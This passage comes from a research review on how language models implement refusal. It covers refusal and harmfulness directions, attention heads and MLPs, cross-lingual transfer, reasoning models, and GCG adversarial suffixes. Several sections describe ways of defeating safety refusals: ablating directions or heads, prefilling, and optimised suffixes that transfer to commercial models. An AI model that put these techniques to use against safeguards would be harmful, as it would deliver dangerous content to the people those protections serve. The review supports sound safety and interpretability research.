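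The strength at which they added the directions makes that conclusion look firmer than it is. On a test set that the unmodified model refused half the time, Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts with every direction, which left almost no room for differences between the directions to show. There was also an exception in Qwen-7B, where adding the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rates at 50% and 47%, about where they began.

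The paper's most surprising results came from removing refusal directions. Removing the direction for one set of safety refusals turned only 1.8% to 14.1% of refused harmful prompts into answers, depending on the model. This is hard to reconcile with the near-total loss of refusal that Arditi and colleagues measured in Llama-3 8B, one of the same three models, or with the paper's own statement that removing this direction makes safety refusals collapse. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets turned 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals into answers. Because this is still a single direction, the result supports a large shared component, although the paper's title argues for more than one direction.

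Joad and colleagues reached a similar view using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation into a few features from a large dictionary. They found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share and a long tail of features specific to particular topics or styles.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the shared-baseline problem by giving each kind of refusal its own matched controls. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts. Each group covers one topic and contains a prompt that a model should decline because it asks about something fictional or unverifiable, one that it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, which is better evidence of a common component than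 a similarity measured with a shared baseline.

The overlap was lopsided, however. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly. One trained on the knowledge cases classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

Refusals that a model gives because it was instructed to refuse everything seem to depend much less on the safety direction than refusals of harmful requests do. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and adding up to four more helped little. Removing that direction did little to stop the instructed refusals, and even five directions derived from instructed refusals could not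 control them reliably.

The method may partly explain the second result. Wang, Miehling and colleagues derived the safety directions from prompts alone but the general ones from prompts followed by complete replies, so the two sets describe different moments in the model's processing. It is also unsurprising that a model keeps refusing while its input still contains an instruction to refuse. The safety that Llama-2 retains under its default system message may have a similar cause.

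*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the activations behind over-refusal vary along more dimensions than those behind refusals of harmful requests, and suggests that removing a few directions may therefore not be enough to correct over-refusal. But this result measures only how varied the activations are, and varied inputs can still lead to a single decision.

### The same direction in other languages

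If the direction represents something more general than English refusal phrases, removing it should also reduce refusals in other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages. They removed the English direction from Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models and tested 572 harmful requests per language. The models answered far more of these requests in every language.

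Directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well. In three models, removing any one of them raised harmful compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages where the model had refused reliably. The directions from different languages were also nearly parallel. These results are good evidence that the direction does not merely encode particular words, since refusals in Thai and German begin with different tokens.

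Compliance with harmful requests varied widely between languages, even though they shared a refusal direction. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to poorer separation between harmful and harmless requests in languages other than English. Their own measure of separation doesn't fit that explanation well, because for this model it is higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), although the model complied with only 3.5% of the German requests.

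Yoruba was the only language in the study with very few resources for language technology. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
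|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Because the model already answered most requests in Bashkir and Tajik, Ivanova measured how much of the remaining gap each removal closed:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

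where $c$ is the share of requests answered. By this measure, removing the English direction closed 89% of the gap in Tajik, though the raw increase was only seven percentage points. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model answer fewer Bashkir requests than before.

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably control refusal in any language. That is fair for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, whose direction closed 63% of the gap in Belarusian. The results are probably weak because the model seldom refuses harmful requests in these two languages, and a difference of means can capture refusal only if the model refuses the harmful requests used to compute it. The Bashkir signal also most closely resembled the English direction at layers 35 to 40, after layer 30, the source of the English direction. The model may therefore have a usable refusal signal in Bashkir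 that this extraction missed.

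## Recognising harm and producing a refusal in the network

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. The refusal direction doesn't distinguish these cases, because it could contain signals for both harm and refusal.

### Harm at the end of the request, refusal before the reply

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for separate signals of harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. They compared the residual stream at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last template token before the reply. Both positions can attend to the whole request. They had noticed that chat models refuse significantly fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggests that refusal forms at those tokens.

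Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the researchers collected exceptions: harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They then checked whether each exception lay closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests or to the cluster of answered harmless ones. The table shows the general tendency.

| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster just before the reply |
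|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The vectors group by whether the request is harmful when measured at the end of the request, and by how the model is about to respond when measured just before the reply. The second grouping is unsurprising, because the network computes the first reply token from that position. The first is more informative, because it separates harmful from harmless requests even when the model went on to respond wrongly. However, differences in subject matter could produce a similar grouping, so the researchers also intervened on the signal.

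Researchers defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters of activations at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions.

Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether each request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer for a harmless request was thus "No", the word that resembles a refusal.

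| Request | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The results are good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses the request. If the direction only promoted refusal words, the answer to a harmless request would have stayed "No".

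The results for the refusal direction support the view that it promotes refusal words, but give little evidence about whether it also affects the model's judgement of harm, which makes them harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that it generally leaves this judgement unchanged, because the model still answers "No" for harmless requests. But a direction that promotes the word "No" would produce that answer whatever the judgement, and this one also turned the correct "Certainly" into "No" for harmful requests. In the comments on a LessWrong post about the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work at the shallower level of answering "No", and left open whether models represent declining as a concept.

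The harm signal also sometimes persists when a model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found the signal largely unchanged. They also built a classifier from the signal and tested it on persuasive prompts that had got Qwen2 to answer harmful requests. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

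Harm can also remain readable after a prefilled opening. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used the harmfulness direction to detect every harmful prompt under a prefilling attack, with no false alarms. The direction was much less precise for controlling refusal. At the best settings, adding it throughout the reply restored refusal on 71% to 83% of harmful prompts but also caused refusals on 40% to 50% of harmless ones. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions.

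### Measuring recognition and refusal writing

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (October 2026), Weng, He and colleagues asked which parts of a layer recognise harm and which produce a refusal. They compared 18 base models with their aligned (instruct) versions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters.

To measure recognition, the researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Its input was a single update, the vector that one layer's attention or MLP adds to the residual stream. They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

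To measure refusal writing, they took the residual stream at some point in the network and applied the model's final output step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This gives a score $z_v$ for each vocabulary entry $v$. The refusal evidence in a residual-stream vector $h$ is

$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of refusal tokens and $\mathcal{C}$ a set of compliant ones. The refusal writing of an attention or MLP update is the change in RES when the network adds it. The researchers averaged this change over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, so an update that favours refusal words equally on all prompts scores zero.

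Suppose one MLP raises RES from −1 to 3 on harmful prompts and from −2 to −1.5 on harmless ones. It adds 4 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones, a difference of 3.5. A RES of 3 means the refusal tokens together are about 20 times as likely as the compliant tokens.

For a chat model, these differences add up over every attention and MLP update to the final difference in RES between harmful and harmless prompts, because the updates form an unbroken sequence and every prompt starts from the same template token. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests will therefore almost inevitably have a larger total, so the useful result is how that total divides between attention and MLPs, and between layers.

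### What changes with training

Training did not systematically improve recognition. In all 36 models, the probes worked better on attention updates than on MLP updates, and the gap was largest in early layers. Adding the early attention updates also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the residual stream, whereas adding MLP updates made almost no difference or slightly reduced the separation.

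Early attention has an advantage partly because, in any transformer, only attention can bring information about the request to a template token.

Refusal writing changed much more. MLP writing increased in all 18 pairs and attention writing in 12, and the MLPs wrote more than attention in every instruct model. The MLPs also cancelled each other out less, with their negative contributions falling from 78% of the size of their positive ones before training to 32% afterwards.

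To check that the MLPs weren't just writing more for all words, Weng and colleagues compared the positive writing for refusal words with that for 16 matched control vocabularies. The ratio of refusal to control writing rose from 1.1 to 4.2. They also tested four sets of refusal and compliant words in three models. MLP writing increased with training in all 12 combinations and exceeded attention writing in 11.

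This pattern fits the idea that training links refusal to an existing harm signal. An exploratory study of the OLMo model, *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, found that harm directions from late in pretraining could modestly steer the finished chat model, while directions from any stage after pretraining were much more effective.

The writing also appeared to move towards the end of the network. The final quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23.0% of the positive MLP writing before training, close to the 25% expected from an even spread, and 63.9% after training.

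However, the models in this comparison differed in how they were tested as well as in their training. The researchers gave each instruct model its chat template and measured it just before the answer, but measured each base model at the last token of its input. They repeated the test on six pairs, using identical plain text and the same measurement position for both models in each pair.

| Model pair | MLP writing, base | MLP writing, instruct | Final quarter's share, base | Final quarter's share, instruct |
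|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

MLP writing increased in all six pairs, but the share from the final quarter of layers increased in only two. Stronger MLP writing is therefore a robust effect of training, while the shift to late layers seems to depend heavily on the chat format. The matched test covered only writing, so the finding that recognition doesn't improve still depends on the unmatched comparison.

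The recognition and writing scores also help with over-refusal. Among the harmless prompts in XSTest, those that a model refused had higher averages on both scores than those it answered, though their recognition scores stayed below those of harmful prompts. Over-refusal therefore seems to begin partly with how the model assesses the request. Weng and colleagues also used the scores to choose a reminder about safety or helpfulness for each prompt. Three failure rates averaged 30.3% with both scores, 38.1% with recognition alone and 35.0% with writing alone, so each score provides some information that the other lacks.

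### Testing whether attention acts through the MLPs

These measurements do not show that producing a refusal depends on the harm signal in attention. To test that, Weng and colleagues ran matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and copied attention updates from one run into the other at selected layers. If copying updates from the harmful prompt makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless one, those updates carry something that causes refusal.

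They then repeated the swap but reset selected later MLP updates to their values in the original run. If attention influences refusal by changing what the MLPs write, the reset should cancel much of the effect. The table covers swaps from harmful into harmless prompts, with the models' reasoning mode off. The last column shows what share of the change in final refusal evidence the reset removed.

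| Model | Refusals per 100 harmless prompts, unmodified | After the attention swap | After the swap and MLP reset | Effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 | 65% |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 | 19% |

Resetting later updates of any kind might weaken the effect, so the researchers compared resetting MLP updates with resetting attention updates at the same layers, using new prompts and every model except Qwen3.5-9B. Resetting the MLP updates removed 27% to 83% of the effect. Resetting the attention updates removed at most 19%, and in two models it made the effect larger.

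For these three models, this is strong evidence that attention influences refusal largely through later MLPs. The evidence that particular layers carry this influence is weaker, because in Gemma4-12B, resetting a random set of later MLPs removed 74% of the effect in this direction, compared with 82% for the selected set. The explanation also doesn't clearly apply to Qwen3.5-9B, where swapping attention updates left the number of refusals unchanged.

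### Transplanting weights

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, August 2026) investigates which of an aligned model's weights would make an unaligned model refuse. The researchers created hybrid models by copying selected weights from an aligned model into a matching model without the safety training. They paired RealSafe-R1-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and a safety-tuned Llama model with Llama-3.1-8B. Most tests used 30 harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and its partner answered. The table shows how many of the 30 the hybrid models refused.

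| Pair and test set | All MLP weights copied | All attention weights copied |
|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt | 19 | 5 |
| RealSafe, SGXSTest | 17 | 2 |
| RealSafe, AdvBench | 27 | 10 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 21 | 5 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 4 | 0 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 17 | 0 |

In a larger test on the RealSafe pair, the hybrid with the MLP weights refused 61 of every 100 harmful prompts, while the hybrid with the attention weights refused 8. The MLP hybrid also over-refused, rejecting 33 of 100 harmless prompts chosen in a similar way, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid.

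The MLPs have a consistent advantage, but they also contain roughly four times as many weights as attention in Llama-3.1-8B and about seven times as many in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some of the advantage may therefore come from copying more of the aligned model.

Zong and colleagues next divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. They added blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that raised refusals most. They ran this search once for each of the six combinations of model pair and test set, and layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) came first every time.

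That result is less decisive than it sounds, because a secondary rule, which counted other safe answers, had to break ties on SGXSTest in both pairs. Five blocks tied at 3 refusals in the RealSafe pair, and all eight blocks scored zero in the Llama pair. In the Llama pair, layers 8 to 11 alone produced no more than 2 refusals in 30 on any test set.

In the 100-prompt test on RealSafe, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals, the next-best block produced 11, and all the MLPs together produced 61. Copying both attention and MLP weights from the second half of the network gave 44 refusals, compared with 24 from the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11. Layers 8 to 11 seem to contribute more than an average block, but most of the transferable refusal lies elsewhere or depends on combinations of blocks.

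The blocks also interact. As the researchers added them to the RealSafe hybrid, refusals in the 100-prompt test rose from 13 to 64 with six blocks, then fell to 61 with the seventh. In five of the six smaller searches, adding another aligned block also reduced refusals at least once.

### Why the two locations can differ

Changing weights in the middle of a network can produce a refusal signal that appears only in much later layers. Suppose a middle MLP writes an amount $g$ of some feature when a request is harmful, and a late MLP adds 5 to the refusal evidence whenever $g$ exceeds 1. Safety training raises $g$ from 0.5 to 2 and changes nothing else. The late MLP now adds 5 when a request is harmful, even though its own weights haven't changed.

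Training leaves the late MLP's weights unchanged, but its contribution to refusal rises from 0 to 5. Measuring how much each layer writes towards refusal would therefore place the whole change in the late layer. However, copying the late MLP's weights into the original model would transfer none of the refusal, while copying the middle MLP's weights would transfer all of it.

The measure of refusal writing also favours late layers by design. It treats each vector as if the network ended there, so it doesn't count features in a middle layer that later layers will turn into refusal words. Zong and colleagues similarly say that their experiments show where safety-relevant information is stored, not how the network computes with it. In the 28-layer RealSafe model, layers 8 to 11 lie about 30% to 40% of the way through the network, within the range where Arditi and colleagues found their refusal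 directions.

### A few attention heads

Other researchers have traced safety to attention heads, the components of each attention layer. Each head draws information from particular earlier tokens, and the layer adds the heads' outputs together. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) searched for the heads that matter most to refusal and concluded that some of them extract information crucial for safety.

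*SafeSeek* (2026) describes a method in which researchers score each head by how much the probability of refusal drops on average when they remove it, counting any increase as zero. A greedy search then assembles a group of heads with a large combined effect.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by how much they write along the refusal direction $r$:

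$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\|r\|}$$

where $O_h$ is the output of head $h$ at the last token. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50 harmful prompts. In Llama 3, removing the 50 top-ranked heads, about 5% of the total, was enough for the model to write a detailed answer to a request it had refused. The top heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers.

This ranking has two weaknesses as a way to find the source of refusal. It uses the absolute value, so a head that works strongly against refusal ranks as highly as one that strongly supports it. It also selects heads that write along the refusal direction, so removing them partly repeats the experiment of removing that direction. The damage also becomes less specific as more heads are removed. With 150 heads removed, Qwen-7B responded to 36% of prompts with a stock reply that it did not understand the request, and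 removing around 200 made the models' output too short or incoherent to assess.

Removing fewer heads can have almost no effect. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) removed up to 20 top-ranked heads from Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma models and changed at most one refusal per model in a test of 50 prompts. The studies ranked heads differently, so their results don't directly conflict. But the results make it unlikely that a small group of heads is indispensable for refusal.

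The results for heads are compatible with those for MLPs. Heads carry information about the request to the positions before the reply, so removing enough of them would keep the signal that triggers refusal from reaching the MLPs, even if safety training had mostly changed the MLPs' weights. Huang and colleagues also found that randomly disabling heads during training spreads the safety behaviour over more of them.

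### Shared detection, uneven refusal across languages

Models often refuse less reliably in languages other than English, even when the languages share a refusal direction. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) investigated whether this happens because the model fails to detect harm or because it fails to produce a refusal. The study tested Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages, with prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

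The model's representations of harm looked similar across languages in the middle of the network. At layer 11, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. A probe trained to identify the prompt's language was 99.6% accurate at layer 1, but only 40% accurate at layer 11 (chance was 17%). Its accuracy recovered to 96% at the final layer, layer 18.

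The difference between refusing and complying was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. This difference grew about sixfold between layers 11 and 18.

Adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single forward pass briefly made refusal words more likely, but the effect disappeared before the output. Adding it each time the model generated a token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of the harmless requests. Detecting harm therefore influences refusal in this model, but it takes many generated tokens.

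This mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its MLPs, called experts, for each token. Two methods of attributing its output to individual components indicated that the last layer's experts pushed strongly towards refusal. Attention in the same layer pushed against refusal almost as strongly. Halving that attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little damage to its predictions of ordinary text. Editing the individual attention heads that seemed responsible had no measurable effect, but most of those runs ended before the model had committed to an answer.

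Kompella and Mahajan suggest that refusal varies across languages because the model uses different experts for different languages. The sets of experts most strongly associated with harm in English and in the Indian languages overlapped considerably at layer 11 but had almost nothing in common at the last layer. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing which experts the model uses. The harm signal was also stronger in English, so some of the gap could come from weaker detection of harm in the Indian languages.

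Kompella and Mahajan found a similar arrangement of opposing components in the unrelated Qwen3-30B-A3B. But they ran it without reasoning, so only the Sarvam-30B results support the claim that refusal builds up over generated tokens.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought between the request and the answer, during which a refusal could form or disappear. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from the final layer's output and applied it throughout the chain of thought. In several models with weak safety, including Qwen and Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the predicted probability of refusal rose to about the level of well-aligned models and stayed there. It then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that end the reasoning, a drop that Yin and colleagues named the refusal cliff.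 Safer models, such as Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no drop.

Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But their probe may not distinguish an intention to refuse from recognition of harm. Its examples of refusal came from a set of harmful requests and its examples of compliance from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to detect harm. On that reading, these models recognise harm during their reasoning but never go on to produce a refusal.

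Weng and colleagues' measurements support this interpretation. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, harm remained readable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. MLP refusal writing was weak at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning and did not accumulate, then jumped to a median of 16.8 at the start of the answer. With reasoning off, the median at the same point was 13.9, so the jump doesn't depend on a written chain of thought.

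Some of the jump probably comes from the choice of words. Words that open a refusal are more likely at the start of an answer than in the middle of a chain of thought, whether or not the model goes on to refuse. Low refusal writing during reasoning therefore doesn't show that the decision is still open, because the model might represent an early decision to refuse in a form this measure can't detect.

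To explain the cliff, Yin and colleagues passed each attention head's output through the probe separately. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. Removing 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Before any intervention, the two distilled models that Yin and colleagues later fine-tuned had rates of 31% and 32% on JailbreakBench.

The ablation is evidence that some heads suppress refusal, as the last attention layer does in Sarvam-30B. It doesn't show that those heads are the whole cause, because Yin and colleagues did not examine the MLPs, which may act on the heads' output. They also acknowledge that removing heads can damage other abilities and that the rest of a network can compensate for a missing part.

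Ending the reasoning early made the cliff smaller and refusals more common in these models. In the prefilling tests by Struppek and colleagues, however, GPT-OSS refused far less often without its reasoning, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

Some models' templates still contain an empty thinking section when reasoning is switched off. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found attention heads, mostly in lower layers, that attend strongly to this section when the request is harmful. Removing them lowered a probe's refusal score more than removing random heads did. Like the template tokens in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, these markers seem to help the model refuse, although they themselves contain no information about the request.

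A chain of thought also disrupts simple steering of refusal, as *Beyond a Single Direction* found using refusal directions taken from the end of the request and from the end of the reasoning.

Training can repair the cliff with relatively few examples. Yin and colleagues chose the 700 examples with the largest drops from a safety dataset of about 40,000 and fine-tuned the two distilled models on them. Attack success rates on JailbreakBench fell to 5% and 3%, compared with 2.5% and 1% after training on the full dataset. The other selection methods they compared used at least 5,600 examples, so it is unclear how much choosing by the size of the drop mattered. Still, a small number of examples would be expected to suffice if the models could already recognise harm and mainly had to learn to act on it.

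## Adversarial suffixes as a test of robustness

An adversarial suffix is a string added to the end of an otherwise unchanged request. Most of these strings look like gibberish because an automated search picks the tokens only for their effect on the model. Anyone who can send a message can use a suffix, whereas prefilling requires control over the start of the reply.

*HARC* lists suffixes separately from other jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its refusals. A persuasive rewrite rewords the request, for example by supplying a respectable reason for it. A role-play prompt asks the model to answer as a character with different rules. Both are readable and work through their meaning. A random suffix looks much like an adversarial one but isn't produced by a search, so it is a useful control. If random characters work equally well, the search didn't make the suffix more effective.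 Some programs use a second model to rewrite whole requests in ordinary language, so automation alone doesn't define a suffix attack.

### What the search optimises

Most suffix research descends from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. For a request $x$, GCG looks for a suffix $s$ that minimises

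$$L(s) = -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, s)$$

where $a$ is an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. In the earlier invented example, "Sure here is" had a probability of 0.00855, which is a loss of 4.76. A suffix that raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.01 to 0.6 and changed nothing else would cut the loss to 0.67.

Zou and colleagues use a target that begins with "Sure" and restates the request, which is meant to keep the reply on the subject. If the target were only "Sure", a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make it likely. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because a request has many possible answers, the chosen one might be unlikely for that model, and the suffix would fit only that request.

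Tokens are discrete, so the search can't improve a suffix by small adjustments. GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate which single-token replacements would lower the loss, tries a sample of them on the model, keeps the best one and repeats. Computing the gradients requires the model's weights.

### From the opening to a harmful answer

The suffix search's loss covers only the affirmative opening. If safety alignment is shallow, as Qi and colleagues argue, making the opening likely is enough to make harm likely. Suppose a suffix makes the opening 90% likely and has no further effect on the reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat's harm rate after five prefilled tokens was 42%, so about 38% of its replies would be harmful (0.9 × 0.42). The rate for the model trained to recover from such openings was 2.8%, so about 2.5% of its replies would be harmful, even though the search met its objective equally well.

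It is doubtful that adversarial suffixes work only by making the model begin with an affirmative opening. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) prefilled such an opening and compared GCG suffixes with random ones. Many of the GCG suffixes made the prefilling attack more successful, so they must have had some other effect.

Even after an affirmative opening, the model may not give a harmful answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues found replies that agreed to help and then refused in the next sentence. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, a 2026 paper, reports that a suffix optimised on 25 requests got Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B to comply, but with answers about unrelated subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. The answers' average harmfulness scores were 0.049 and 0.026 respectively, on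 a scale from 0 to 1. This resembles the joke problem, even though the suffix was optimised with the kind of objective meant to prevent it.

### Universality and transfer

A suffix is more universal the more requests it works on, including requests not used to find it. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure this as the share of a large set of harmful requests on which a suffix succeeds. They optimised 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Suffixes optimised for one request can therefore work on others, but how many varies widely between suffixes produced by the same procedure.

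A suffix transfers if it works on a model that the search didn't use. Transfer matters most for commercial services, whose weights attackers usually don't have. A suffix can be universal on one model and useless on every other. Some papers, however, use "universal" for suffixes that transfer.

To find a single suffix that worked on many requests, Zou and colleagues minimised the sum of the losses for 25 requests. They then tested the resulting suffix on 100 new requests. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. To test whether suffixes transfer between models, they optimised suffixes on versions of Vicuna and a similar model, Guanaco, and tried them on commercial models with 388 requests. The table shows the 2023 success rates in percent.

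| Model | Request alone | Request plus an instruction to begin "Sure, here's" | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 34.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 66.0 |

The paper by Zou and colleagues gives the attack success rate for GPT-4 as 53.6% in the text but 46.9% in the table. The PaLM 2 figures count an attack as successful if any of eight sampled replies complied, so they aren't comparable with the rest. Zou and colleagues suggest that transfer to OpenAI's models was high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Transfer fell when the search for suffixes ran too long, which looks like overfitting to the source models.

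A year later, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search for suffixes and tested transfer to 13 open models. They measured how much the suffixes increased each model's rate of harmful replies over its rate without a suffix. The average increase was zero for Llama2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one Starling model, all trained with preference methods. Suffixes didn't even transfer reliably between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

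Models that had learned to refuse only through supervised fine-tuning were much easier to attack, including some that rarely answered plain harmful requests. Preference training may explain the difference, but the groups also differ in developer and safety data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

### How newer models fare

Small open models remain vulnerable to a direct search for adversarial suffixes. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three models in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. They used AdvBench (the test set from the original GCG paper) and a set of harmful coding requests. The table gives average success rates in percent.

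| Model | AdvBench, phrase matching | AdvBench, GPT-4o as judge | Coding requests, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3 | 62.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7 | 39.9 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not reported | 4.0 | 12.3 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist better, probably because their loss is harder to optimise, but a comparison of three models from three developers can't establish that. GPT-OSS-20B, the largest, is also the newest and the only one that reasons before it answers. The researchers also kept the search short to save computing time, and a search of fixed length may make less progress on a larger model.

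Other results for mid-sized models support the same conclusion but don't settle it. In the 2026 experiment, the procedure that failed on the two larger Qwen2.5 models gave an average harmfulness score of 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B, both for requests used in the search and for new ones. These models date from 2024, and even the 32-billion-parameter Qwen is much smaller than the largest open-weight models of 2026.

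Most recent evidence on deployed systems concerns jailbreaks in general. Several early defences filtered the input, because gibberish is fairly easy to detect. When filters are in place, an attack's success rate reflects the whole system and not just the model. Meade and colleagues cited this, and the possibility that a company had patched its model against known suffixes, as reasons not to use results from proprietary models to draw conclusions about transfer.

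*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that experts and attack algorithms can still consistently get past the safeguards of frontier systems, but that developers have made this significantly harder. It cites a study that identified over 60,000 exploits against 19 production systems. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attempts from the most effective family of attacks. Successful attacks usually needed only one or two steps, and robustness sometimes improved and sometimes declined between versions. None of these figures is a suffix success rate, so they aren't comparable with the 2023 table.

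### What a success rate depends on

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and do so accurately. The paper likens comparing a single-attempt rate with a best-of-many rate to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

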